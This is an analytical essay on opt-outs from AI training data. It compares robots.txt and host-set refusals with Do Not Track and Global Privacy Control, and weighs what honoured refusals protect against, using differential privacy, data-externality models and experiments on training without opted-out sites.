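Collectors could take low uptake as a sign that most people don't mind, and for some website owners that is probably right. Mehri and colleagues' sample included 168 companies that make developer tools or infrastructure. Only three of them blocked a training crawler, though their staff surely have the skills to do it. These companies want people to find them, and may be happy to have their products included in a chatbot's training data.

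The artists wanted to refuse but often could not, so indifference is a poor explanation for their inaction. Distrust does not explain much of it either. Among those who had not heard of robots.txt before the survey, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, yet most still said they would use it.

The two explanations can be roughly compared on Squarespace, where all customers have the same opt-out button. In Lawenda's five countries, 0.19% of live Squarespace sites had turned it on, compared with 17% of Liu and colleagues' artists, a rate nearly ninety times as high. The groups differ in country and date, but a gap this large suggests that motivation matters a great deal. Still, 83% of the artists had not turned it on, even though many people in their profession say they want to opt out.

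Low uptake therefore means different things in different groups. A start-up that leaves its robots.txt unchanged has probably lost nothing it cares about, while an illustrator who does the same may have wanted to refuse but not known how. A collector that checks only this file can't distinguish between them, and an opt-out rule lets it use the work of both.

### When a vendor refuses for its customers

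Delegated opt-outs complicate the case against opt-outs because they protect people who never act. If a host with a fifth of a country's websites made refusal the default, and 60% of its sites carried that refusal, as on Shoptet, about 12% of the country's sites would refuse training. That is three times the Czech rate, and site owners wouldn't need to know about robots.txt.

When a host sets refusals by default, the protection depends on the host. It could remove thousands of refusals in one software update, just as Shoptet added them. If a host adds no refusal, its customers' content remains open to training even if they never made a choice. There are separate disputes over whether a preset refusal counts as the owner's choice and whether it has legal force.

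The effectiveness of a delegated opt-out also depends on its format. IdoSell's file blocks AI crawlers by name, using the standard syntax that large companies' crawlers already read. Shoptet uses a Content Signals line, which works only with collectors that have written software to read it. Shoptet's default may therefore have raised the Czech opt-out rate far more than it has reduced the amount of Czech text used for training.

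The vendors with these defaults also may not serve the people who most want to refuse. Shoptet and IdoSell host online shops, which are among the sites least likely to opt out on their own. Among the artists' hosts that Liu and colleagues studied, only Carbonmade disallowed AI crawlers by default, and it hosted 1.5% of the artists' sites. ArtStation hosted 20.4% and had no such rule in its robots.txt, although it gave automated visitors a test similar to a captcha.

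## Why did Do Not Track fail, and does the comparison hold?

Shoptet's preset refusal has a precedent in web browsers. In 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would by default send every website a signal, called Do Not Track, that the user did not want to be tracked. Advertisers refused to accept this as the user's own choice. All the major browsers came to offer Do Not Track, but few companies acted on it. AI training signals also depend on the recipient to comply, so they could fail in the same way.

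### One header instead of a hundred cookies

When the tenant opens a news article about evictions, his browser fetches the article from the newspaper and often other material from advertising companies. An advertising company can store a cookie, a small text file, in his browser and use it to recognise him on other sites that carry its ads. If he later looks at flats on one of those sites, the company can connect the two visits.

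By 2009 the major advertising companies offered opt-outs, which were stored as cookies. Each company needed its own cookie, and people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy deleted their opt-outs too. In *The History of the Do Not Track Header*, Soghoian (2011), a privacy researcher, describes writing a browser add-on that kept these cookies in place. It eventually held more than 100 of them, and Soghoian spent evenings looking for new advertising companies to add.

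In July 2009 he and Sid Stamm, an engineer at Mozilla, built a prototype that put the refusal in an HTTP header, a line of text the browser sends with every request. The same header would reach every company, including ones the user had never heard of. The prototype sent two headers, one for refusing tracking and one for refusing only the use of browsing data to choose ads. They included the second because many companies' existing opt-outs covered only that use.

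Soghoian presented the idea to advertisers at a meeting that month, and none showed any interest. *Breaking News*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that convened the meeting, also reports that few people there were open to it. Soghoian thought that no advertising company would look for a header that browsers didn't send, and that browser makers wouldn't add a header that nobody read.

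Regulators changed the browser makers' minds. In July 2010, Jon Leibowitz, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a Senate hearing that the commission was exploring a do-not-track list. According to the digital rights group EFF, the FTC endorsed the header that year, and the idea was suggested as an alternative to regulation. In January 2011, *opting-out of behavioral ads* (Stamm, 2011) proposed adding the header to Firefox, and a test version of Firefox 4 soon included it.

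In its final form, the header was "DNT: 1" for refusing tracking and "DNT: 0" for consenting to it. Mayer (2011) added the second value to distinguish people who consented from people who had expressed no preference, whose browsers would send no header.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, formed a working group on Do Not Track in 2011. By 2018, all the major browsers had implemented the Do Not Track header, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But W3C closed the group in January 2019. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the standard, attributes the closure to too little deployment and no sign that browser makers or advertising companies planned more. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025.

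### What counted as tracking

Programmers could write the header in minutes, but the working group spent years trying to decide what a company should do when it received one. Stamm had called the definition of tracking "hotly debated" before the group existed. His minimum definition covered advertising companies that record which sites a person visits and use the profile to choose ads. A reader of his post objected that most people would also expect the setting to stop a shop from following them around the web with its own ads.

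Fielding and Singer define tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts, or using the data outside the context it came from. A context is anything that one party controls or several parties control jointly. A newspaper could therefore record what the tenant reads on its own site despite "DNT: 1", but an advertising company shouldn't combine that record with his visit to the property site.

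The Do Not Track header standard doesn't require a recipient of the signal to do anything in particular. A company could implement it correctly, report that it was tracking the user anyway, and still conform. The group put the requirements for recipients in a separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), which sets out practices that a company "may claim adherence" to. Four of the document's five editors had left the job by 2014.

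### The default dilemma

Microsoft's plan to switch on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer 10 alarmed the American advertising industry. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs AdChoices, said it would not require its members to honour a signal that a browser maker had set. Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, changed the default configuration of Apache, a widely used program for running websites, so that it discarded the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. According to SuikaWiki, he titled the change "Apache does not tolerate deliberate abuse of open standards". Microsoft gave up the default in 2015.

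The standard supported the advertisers on this point. It requires a browser to send no DNT header until the user has made a deliberate choice, and warns that a preset "DNT: 1" would make the header meaningless. Stamm had similarly defended Firefox's choice to leave the header off by default, because he doubted that websites would honor it if Mozilla decided for everyone.

The advertisers had a point, since a header that every copy of a browser sends contains no information about the person using it. But a missing header contains none either. Unless a law required otherwise, the standard let companies decide how to interpret a missing header. Advertisers wanted proof that people who refused tracking had chosen to, yet they went on tracking people who had never agreed to it.

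If browser makers left the signal off by default, most people would not send it, because people tend to keep default settings. But if browser makers switched it on, recipients could dismiss it as the browser maker's preference rather than the user's.

The standard allowed two ways around this. A browser could ask people for their preference when they first opened it, and someone who picked a browser sold as a privacy tool could count as having chosen. But most people use general-purpose browsers, whose makers had reasons not to ask. Soghoian pointed out in Scientific American's *"Do not track" options in store for Chrome, IE and Firefox* that Google, Microsoft and Apple all had their own advertising networks, while Google paid Mozilla for search deals.

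### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is similar to Do Not Track but has legal backing. A browser sends a header, "Sec-GPC: 1", with each request. *Explaining GPC* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signal as a request not to sell the user's personal data, share it with third parties or use it to target ads elsewhere. California's privacy law gives people a right to opt out of such sales and sharing, and requires companies to accept the signal as a valid opt-out. Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* counts 12 state privacy laws that require companies to honour universal opt-outs.

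California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, has largely taken away companies' power to decide whether a signal that is on by default counts as an opt-out. Under its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a signal is valid if it comes in a commonly used format and the browser or tool makes clear, in its settings or public statements, that the signal opts people out. The company can't demand further proof that the user meant it. If a customer it recognises sends the signal once and later visits without it, the company can't treat its absence as consent.

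If the tenant is signed in to a shop's website when his browser sends the signal, the shop must apply it to his account and to any offline sale of his data. If he isn't signed in and the shop can't connect the browser to him, it applies only to that browser.

CalPrivacy (2026) opened the formal process for revising these rules on 4 December 2026, with comments due by 20 January 2027. The revision would name GPC and require companies to honour a signal before they load trackers that sell or share data.

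#### Getting browsers to offer it

From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will also require browsers to offer an easy-to-use signal. The Markup, in *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), expected the signal to help people across the country, but browser makers can limit its reach. Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reports that Google will probably show the switch only where the law requires it.

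The act requires browsers to offer the signal, but people still have to turn it on. *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* (Heer, 2026) reports that the first test version of Apple's implementation put the checkbox in the Advanced tab under an ambiguous label, while Apple's own anti-tracking features were in the Privacy tab. Firefox 4 had put Do Not Track under Advanced too, and several readers of Stamm's post complained that they couldn't find it.

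#### Enforcement

California's attorney general brought the first public case, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly for ignoring GPC. In November 2026 CalPrivacy announced several more penalties. The car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that it had failed to process opt-out signals, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter and, when it publishes figures on privacy requests, include how many opt-outs came from signals, a number that no AI company has to publish.

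The outdoor retailer Filson received a smaller fine, $217,987, because it could not afford a multi-million-dollar one. The agency also ordered it to stop selling or sharing data from people's devices with advertising technology companies until it could certify that it complied. This ban could cost a business that depends on targeted ads more than the fine.

The case against Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, shows how a refusal can fail. De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement*, explains that Polaris had set up some trackers so that they ignored GPC. In one test, clicking "Decline All" caused a Meta tracker to send out personal data. Some trackers also passed the visitor's browser on to other companies, so California's privacy agency counted at least five violations for each affected visit. Polaris neither admitted nor denied most of the findings, and agreed to pay California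 $910,986. It paid Minnesota another $150,000 in that state's first case under its privacy law, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches $150,000 settlement with Polaris* (2026).

These cases are still rare. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists 12 companies between September 2025 and August 2026. Most were data brokers accused under a different law, and only four cases involved the act that covers opt-out signals. The attorney general can also bring cases, but a company that ignores GPC has so far faced a low chance of a penalty.

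### How many companies honour GPC

Consumer Reports tested 40 large retailers. Its four testers used software that made them appear to be in Los Angeles or Denver, opened new Chrome profiles and installed a tool that sent GPC. Each tester visited ten retailers, added products to the shopping carts and left. Over the next week, each tester visited ten news and entertainment sites three times to see which ads appeared, then repeated the test with another tester's retailers.

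Twelve of the 40 retailers seemed to target the testers with ads based on those visits. The evidence was close to conclusive for nine of them, because the ads showed the same products or were labeled as based on browsing activity. American Eagle, for instance, kept showing a tester ads for the distressed jeans and T-shirt from the abandoned cart.

The remaining 28 did not necessarily comply. Some might not have been running ads that week, and a company could have shared the data without an ad appearing on those ten sites. So the 30% is more likely too low than too high, unless the law doesn't cover these ads at all. Pottery Barn argued that its ads fell outside the opt-out because they came from visits to a single website. Stamm's reader had worried about that gap in 2011. Consumer Reports, which helped found GPC and campaigns for stronger privacy laws, thinks the companies are wrong.

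Two larger audits come from firms that sell privacy compliance software and benefit if companies think they have a problem. Dinzeo, a legal journalist, reports that Privado found 76 of the 100 most visited American websites didn't honour opt-out signals, and that DataGrail found the same for 75% of more than 5,000 sites. These figures may be so much higher than Consumer Reports' because checking for trackers that still run catches breaches that never result in an ad.

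Justin Yedor, a lawyer who specialises in California privacy law, objected that many people who send GPC live in states where companies may ignore it, so a site that doesn't respond isn't necessarily breaking the law. That is a fair objection to treating the 75% as a rate of lawbreaking, but people whose refusals were ignored still went unprotected. A later audit of 7,634 sites, in March 2026, found that Google ignored the signal in 86% of cases, according to Rijo.

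Privado's chief executive, Vaibhav Antil, blamed most failures on bad configuration. A marketing team can add a tracker with one click, and nobody checks whether it respects refusals. The Polaris findings fit that account, though companies have less reason to look for mistakes that bring in advertising revenue.

### Which cause mattered most

The usual explanation for Do Not Track's failure is that no law required companies to honour it. Olejnik, a privacy researcher, notes that Twitter honoured the header at first and later stopped, and that nobody could punish a company for ignoring it. GPC shows that a legal duty makes some difference, since regulators can now fine companies and order them to stop selling data. But if the audits are even roughly right, many sites ignored GPC years after California began requiring them to honour it, so a duty that regulators seldom enforce doesn't produce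 general compliance.

The dispute over what "tracking" meant explains less of the failure. By August 2015 the header protocol was stable enough for W3C to ask companies to implement it, and it defined the term. Companies that wanted to comply could have used that definition, or a stricter one, at any time in the following three years. In the first draft of its closing statement, the group blamed W3C members for not implementing the standard. Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, suggested that too few websites were willing to implement it.

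Companies had little reason to honour Do Not Track. Ads shown to people who opt out earn much less, so a company that complied would have given up revenue while its competitors kept theirs. The advertising industry did offer its own opt-out, on terms that lost it less revenue. The Markup's *I Tried to Use the Ad Tech Industry's Tool to Opt Out* describes a reporter who used that tool, AdChoices, to send opt-outs to 129 companies. In Firefox only 38 requests went through, because AdChoices relied on third-party cookies that Firefox blocked. The reporter had to switch off that protection to use the tool, and the companies could still collect data after he opted out.

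Researchers could detect breaches, but users couldn't see them, and some people also blame Do Not Track's failure on that. *Do Opt-Outs Really Opt Me Out?* (Bui, Tang and Shin, 2022) describes OptOutCheck, a program that tests whether trackers keep their own promises. It finds the opt-out button on a tracker's website, clicks it, records what data the browser still sends to the tracker, and compares that with the tracker's privacy policy.

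The program found working opt-outs on 165 of 2,981 trackers, and 11 of those 165 (about 7%) kept collecting data that their policies said they wouldn't. Bui and colleagues designed the program to avoid false alarms, and it checked only opt-outs based on cookies, so the true number could be higher. Even so, 7% is far below the failure rates in the GPC audits. The studies measured different things, but the gap makes sense if companies mostly honor opt-outs whose terms they wrote and neglect those imposed on them.

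US law may have encouraged this. Bui and colleagues note that the FTC had fined several advertising companies for misleading people about their opt-outs. A company that promised to honour Do Not Track and didn't could face a similar case, but it could avoid that risk by promising nothing. Of the four causes, the cost of complying seems the most important. It gave companies a reason to ignore Do Not Track, and they could do so because they had no duty to honour it. Their interest in keeping data also made it harder to agree on a definition.

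### How AI training signals compare

A reader commenting on Stamm's 2011 post compared Do Not Track to "the now useless robots.txt", predicting that good sites would respect it and bad ones would ignore it. Stamm answered a similar comment by saying that the fair companies had most of the market. Both expected reputable companies to comply, but most didn't. Robots.txt has done better, since most training crawlers run by the large AI developers obey it.

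Robots.txt probably succeeded partly because search engines and websites usually want the same thing, which is for people to find the site's pages. The file also helps search engines by keeping their crawlers away from pages that aren't worth indexing. A training crawler sends the site no readers. In that respect its operator is closer to an advertising company receiving "DNT: 1" than to a search engine, so robots.txt's long record with search is weak evidence of how AI developers will treat refusals that become expensive to honor.

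| | Do Not Track | AI training signals |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses | A person, through a browser | A site owner, or a host on the owner's behalf |
| Who has to comply | Websites and more than 100 advertising companies | A few large developers, plus dataset makers and scraping firms |
| Public promises | Few, and Twitter withdrew its own | Several large developers promise to obey robots.txt; four back the shared token |
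| Legal duty | None in the US | In the EU, developers must respect valid refusals |
| Cost of complying | About half the revenue from an ad | Almost nothing for one page, more if many good sites refuse |
| What the refuser can see | Very little without special tools | Visits from declared crawlers, but not training |

#### Where the analogy fails

The clearest advantage AI signals have over Do Not Track is the small number of large developers. Do Not Track needed more than 100 advertising companies, and the websites that carried their ads, to act against their own interests. When Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared robots.txt token in October 2026, those four companies covered a large part of the market. The advantage shrinks if they buy data from scraping firms, or if someone uses one of the many models from developers that have promised nothing.

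Advertising companies mostly avoided committing to Do Not Track, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described what their crawlers will do. Judging by the FTC's cases over misleading opt-outs, an American regulator could hold them to those statements without a new law on AI training. But the companies can also rewrite the statements. Twitter's reversal broke no law, and keeping a promise about AI training will mean giving up more data if the new token makes refusals more common.

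In the EU, developers have a legal duty to honor opt-outs, which advertisers in the United States never had under Do Not Track. Experience with GPC suggests that some companies will comply because the law requires it, others will argue about what the opt-out covers, and much will depend on how often regulators bring cases.

Site owners can also see more than web users could. The photographer can look for GPTBot in her server log and publish what she finds, whereas the tenant couldn't check an advertising company's servers to learn whether it had obeyed his header. But once the data leaves her site, she can see less of what happens to it than web users could. Consumer Reports caught American Eagle because the jeans turned up in an ad, and training rarely leaves such an obvious trace.

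Delay is also harder to make up for in AI training. An advertising company that began honouring Do Not Track in 2015 could have stopped adding to the tenant's profile and deleted the old one, which was losing value anyway. A developer that starts honouring refusals in 2027 can't undo its earlier training so easily.

#### The dilemma returns

The shared token faces the same default dilemma as Do Not Track. Under both, a missing signal doesn't count as a preference. Refusals through the token spread fastest when a host like Shoptet adds them to its customers' sites, but a collector could then dismiss them as the host's decision, just as advertisers dismissed the Do Not Track signals that Internet Explorer sent by default.

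The collector's argument would be a little weaker than the advertisers'. Internet Explorer users had no contract with the advertising companies that received the signal, and no say in how Microsoft set it up. A shopkeeper pays Shoptet to run a website and might reasonably expect it to make technical choices for the shop, including which bots to refuse. But Shoptet, like Microsoft, can't show that any particular customer knew about the refusal. GPC suggests a solution, because California's rules specify what makes a signal valid and don't leave the recipient to judge whether the sender meant it. The companies behind the shared token wrote no such rule for refusals that a host sets by default.

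## If an opt-out is honoured, what is the person protected from?

Most advertisers ignored Do Not Track, but suppose every collector of training data obeyed each opt-out from the day it arrived. The photographer's own copy of her lighthouse picture and the tenant's letter to his landlord would stay out of every new training set. How much this protects them depends on which harm they are worried about.

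The first harm is reproduction, where a model outputs the photographer's picture, or a passage from the tenant's letter, closely enough for someone to recognise it. The second is inference, where someone uses a model to work out a fact the tenant has not disclosed about himself, such as a health problem. The third is competition, where customers generate pictures they would otherwise have bought from the photographer.

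Removing one record helps most against reproduction, because a model is very unlikely to repeat a long passage that was never in its training data. It helps less against inference and competition, which depend mostly on what many records have in common.

### What one record can change

Differential privacy, a mathematical definition that Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced in 2006, makes this difference exact. It compares what happens when a person's record is in the data with what happens when it is not. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, considers two datasets, D and D′, that differ in at most one row, and a procedure K that involves some randomness. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

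```
Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]
```

In AI training, K is the training procedure and its output is the finished model. S could be the set of all models that would complete the tenant's letter from its opening line. ε limits how much one row can change the probability of any outcome. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained without the tenant's letter has a 10% chance of leading an insurer to refuse him. Adding the letter could multiply that chance by at most exp(0.1), or about 1.105, which would raise it to 11.1%. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the letter couldn't lower the chance below about 9%.

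An honoured opt-out changes the training set from D to D′, so it can protect the tenant only from the difference between the two resulting models. If the developer trained with a small ε, that difference would be slight, and he would be almost as safe without opting out. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. The difference can be large for a record that the model memorises, but it is probably tiny for one that resembles thousands of others.

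### Reproduction

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small language models that differed only in their training data. One model in each pair trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text taken from Common Crawl. The other trained on the same collection without the sites whose robots.txt, as of January 2025, disallowed at least one of a list of AI crawlers.

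They then gave both models the openings of *New York Times* articles from the unfiltered collection and compared the continuations with the originals. The longest matching run of text was on average 8% shorter for the model trained with refusals honoured. Any model will match a few words by chance, so the filter could have removed more than 8% of the memorisation. The models were also too small to memorise much. The filtered model also did slightly worse on factual questions about the articles, scoring 27.5% against the other model's 28.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

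Copies on other sites weakened the effect of filtering. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents in the collection shared a long passage with a *Times* article. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, and many of those were republished articles.

Developers can also reduce reproduction without waiting for anyone to object. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two language models from Swiss public institutions that were trained with a method called Goldfish loss. During training, the program skips a small share of the tokens, so the model never learns to predict them. Whether it skips a token depends on the 50 tokens before it, so an identical passage has the same gaps every time it appears.

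To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some of them 128 times. Given the start of a passage, the models generally continued it no more accurately than they did passages they had never seen. They reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 passages nearly word for word, all from much-copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Web copies of these works have different line breaks, which changes the tokens that the program skips, so one copy can fill the gaps in another.

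This protects the photographer's blog posts whether or not she has opted out. But a slightly altered copy on somebody else's site can undo this protection, just as it can undo her opt-out.

### What other people's data gives away

Dwork uses the example of Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurance premiums rise. They rise whether or not her data were in the study, because the finding itself affects her. The finding may also help her by persuading her to join a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy is meant to ensure that such conclusions are the only source of harm to Mary, but it does nothing to prevent them.

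Dwork acknowledged this limit in 2006, writing that a bad disclosure could still happen and that the person it concerned could not avoid it "through any action or inaction". *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) quotes the passage as evidence that the definition of differential privacy concerns the effects of a person's own data.

In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) accept that others know more about the smoker after the study than before. They don't count this as a leak of his information, since the effect on him would have been the same if he had stayed out. Some people would still call it a loss of privacy, but opting out of the study would not have prevented it.

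The tenant is in a similar position if a letting agent asks a language model to assess applicants from their cover letters. The model may have learned from other people's letters and forum posts which phrases tend to come from people who are behind on their rent. If the tenant uses those phrases, the agent may turn him down, even though no developer has trained a model on his writing.

Economists call it a data externality when one person's decision to share data also reveals something about other people. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) analyses markets in which platforms obtain personal data from their users. Once other people have revealed much about someone, that person has less reason to protect the rest, so the price of data falls and people share too much of it.

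#### A worked example

The simplest case has two people and one trait, such as how likely each is to fall ill. Suppose the two traits are jointly Gaussian (each follows a bell curve, and the link between them is linear), with correlation r. If we measure uncertainty by variance, learning the first person's trait removes a share r² of the uncertainty about the second:

```
Var(second | first) = (1 − r²) × Var(second)
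```

With r = 0.8, this removes 64% of the uncertainty and leaves 36%.

Now suppose that two neighbours each value their privacy at £100, and that this value falls by the same percentage as a company's uncertainty about their trait. Sharing would reveal a neighbour's own trait completely. If neither has shared, the company has to offer the first neighbour £100. If the second has already shared, the first has only £36 of privacy left to sell. When each expects the other to share, both will accept £36. The company then pays £72 in total, while the neighbours lose privacy they valued at £200. If the data are worth £100 to the company, it makes a profit, but the neighbours and the company together are £100 worse off.

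A data market can produce too much sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues identify conditions under which shutting down the market would improve welfare. They also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

AI developers rarely pay individuals for training data, so the tenant mainly has to decide whether opting out is worth the ten minutes it takes to find the setting. If he assumes that most other users will leave training on, which is reasonable because people tend to keep default settings, he has less to gain from opting out.

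He still has something to gain. Suppose everyone's trait has the same correlation r with everyone else's. Data from n other people then remove this share of the uncertainty about his:

```
n × r² / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

As n grows, the share of uncertainty removed approaches r. With r = 0.8, other people's data can never remove more than 80% of the uncertainty. With r = 0.3, the limit is 30%; one person's data remove 9%, and a hundred people's remove about 29%. Many weakly correlated records remove more uncertainty than one, but most of it remains when a trait varies a lot among similar people. Something specific to the tenant, such as the date of his eviction hearing, is barely correlated with anyone else's data, so his refusal to share it keeps nearly all its value.

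### What models lose when developers respect refusals

The photographer's opt-out removes one picture, or one portfolio, from a collection that may contain billions. A calendar publisher can still generate a picture of a lighthouse using a model trained on other photographers' work. Her opt-out might matter more if customers asked for pictures in her style by name, since the model would have to learn that style from work labelled with her name.

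For text, researchers have measured how a model's performance changes when its developer respects all the refusals at once. The data compliance gap, as Fan and colleagues call it, is the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained the same way but without the sites that refused.

Leaving out the sites that had opted out removed 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. The researchers trained each model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens and gave it ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained on everything averaged 42.5%, and the one trained without those sites averaged 42.8%. The second model's lead comes from a single test, WinoGrande, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. Without that test, the second model is 0.3 points behind, so the gap is close to zero either way.

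The team then excluded 1,158 news publishers from the filtered data, whether or not they had refused, to simulate the whole industry opting out. This removed about another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6%. Fan and colleagues think smaller sites and republished articles supplied much of the same knowledge.

The researchers did find that models trained without text from sites that had refused were worse at questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting false claims written to mislead them. They also did worse on medical questions. The researchers took a filtered model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, once with text from nine medical sites that had refused and once without. Adding the medical text raised its score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science questions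 from 44.5% to 46.9%. After a much shorter training run, only the second score had improved. The medical sites supplied about ten times as much text as the ten news sites in a parallel test, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference between the medical and news results.

All these models were tiny by commercial standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would lose more. The gap may also have grown as more sites blocked crawlers. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from popular websites, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that the sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025.

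#### Apertus

The Apertus team applied refusals at a much larger scale, training models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed, took the top million for English and the top million for other languages, and read every robots.txt file they could still reach in January 2025. If a site blocked an AI crawler on their list, they deleted its pages from all their web data going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others.

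This lets a developer leave out the photographer's pages that Common Crawl collected before she refused and can't remove from its old archives. But the team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission, as an opt-out rule would, and did not check sites below the top million in either list.

On general language tests, both finished Apertus models did about as well as open models of similar size from 2024 and 2025. On factual knowledge, the smaller one was also competitive, averaging 56.9 against 53.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of the same size, but the larger one scored lower than comparable models.

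| Model | General language, average score | Factual knowledge, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

We can't attribute the larger model's lower factual score to the opt-outs, because the four models differ in many other ways, including how they were trained. About 40% of Apertus's data, for example, was in languages other than English. The controlled experiments by Fan and colleagues are better evidence about the effect of refusals. Apertus does show that a developer can respect refusals, even late ones, and still produce a usable large model.

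The easier it is to build a capable model without data from people who opted out, the less opting out protects their livelihoods from AI competition.

### What remains in the data

Refusals also change the mix of remaining data, because some kinds of site refuse far more often than others. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived files from September 2023, the shares were 23% and 4.6%.

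By May 2025, about 53% of the reputable sites and 5% of the misinformation sites disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot. A collector that followed those rules would be left with about half as many reputable sites for each misinformation site as one that ignored them.

The difference may be smaller in practice. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also visited the sites while posing as AI crawlers, and about a quarter of each group refused to serve a visitor that called itself ClaudeBot. The researchers didn't examine any training data, so their results concern only what sites allow. A developer's quality filters might later remove much of the misinformation.

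Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, 58.0% of neutral outlets disallowed it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. In FineWeb, the larger dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in 2025.

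They don't claim that refusals caused the fall. Their paper gives conflicting figures for how much the share of strongly partisan material grew, so it is safer to rely only on the finding that it grew. The educational quality of the text did not decline. The share of FineWeb that met the standard for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

These results are compatible with a compliance gap near zero. The ten tests that Fan and colleagues used cover subjects such as school science and common sense, so a model could become more politically slanted without scoring lower on them. If that happens, it harms the people who use the model. A newspaper that opts out keeps its own articles out of training, but its readers may then use a model trained more on articles from its least careful competitors.

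### Models that have already been trained

An honoured opt-out doesn't change models already trained on the photographer's picture. Their weights blend what they learned from it with what they learned from everyone else's work, so they hold no separate entry for her that a developer could delete.

Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. The exact method is to retrain the model from scratch without that data. Training Apertus took up to 4,096 graphics processors, and no developer is likely to repeat such an effort for every objection.

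Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, for instance by training the model to make a certain passage less likely while preserving its other abilities. The developer can then test whether the model still completes the passage. Passing that test is useful evidence that the model no longer reproduces the passage, but only for the prompts the developer tried. A different prompt might still produce it, and further training might restore the model's ability to reproduce it. The developer could also pass the test with a filter that blocks matching outputs and leaves the weights unchanged.

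It is much harder to show that the influence itself has gone. The natural standard, which underlies differential privacy, is that the model should behave like one trained without the record. But two training runs can differ for many reasons. The two models that Fan and colleagues compared were more than five points apart on WinoGrande, yet the researchers did not consider their overall results significantly different. The effect of a single photograph would be far too small to detect amid that much variation. If the model never reproduced her picture in the first place, the photographer has almost no way to tell whether unlearning worked.

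Her best hope is that developers replace their models often. If a developer applies current opt-outs to its old data before each training run, as the Apertus team did, the next model won't be trained on her picture. The old model may stay in use, though, especially if its developer has published the weights. Her picture could also have some influence on later models if developers train them on text or images that the old one generated.

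### Reasons to refuse anyway

People can object to the use of their work itself, as well as to its effect on the finished model. The photographer may not want a company to profit from her work without asking, even if the model would be identical without it. Dwork's definition of differential privacy does not count this objection. Dwork notes that people usually associate a loss of privacy with losing control over who has their information and how it is used. Differential privacy is meant to address what can still go wrong once those problems are solved.

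On this view, a developer that ignores the photographer's refusal wrongs her even if she suffers no measurable loss. This is a good reason to honour opt-outs, but also a reason to be dissatisfied with them, because someone who cares about consent would presumably want the developer to ask first.

A large group's refusal can also affect a model far more than one person's. Under differential privacy, removing one person's row can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε), but for k people the limit rises to exp(kε). With ε = 0.1, one person leaving could change the probability by a factor of up to about 1.1, ten people by up to 2.7, and a hundred people by up to about 22,000. These are upper limits, and the real effect may be far smaller.

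The same is true of the neighbours. The first neighbour's refusal protects £36 of privacy if the second shares, and the full £100 if the second also refuses. Each refusal makes the other more valuable, so the neighbours would do better to decide together. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that people share data through a mediator, and find that this improves efficiency.

A group that withdraws its data can also demand something for its return, and some publishers have negotiated licences this way. Their bargaining power depends on whether the developer can find the same material elsewhere. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that news publishers have less bargaining power than they might expect, at least over general training, because other sites repeat the facts in their articles. A publisher may have more over a private archive, or over new reporting that a chatbot would retrieve to answer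 questions. Medical publishers seem better placed, since removing only nine of their sites made a measurable difference.

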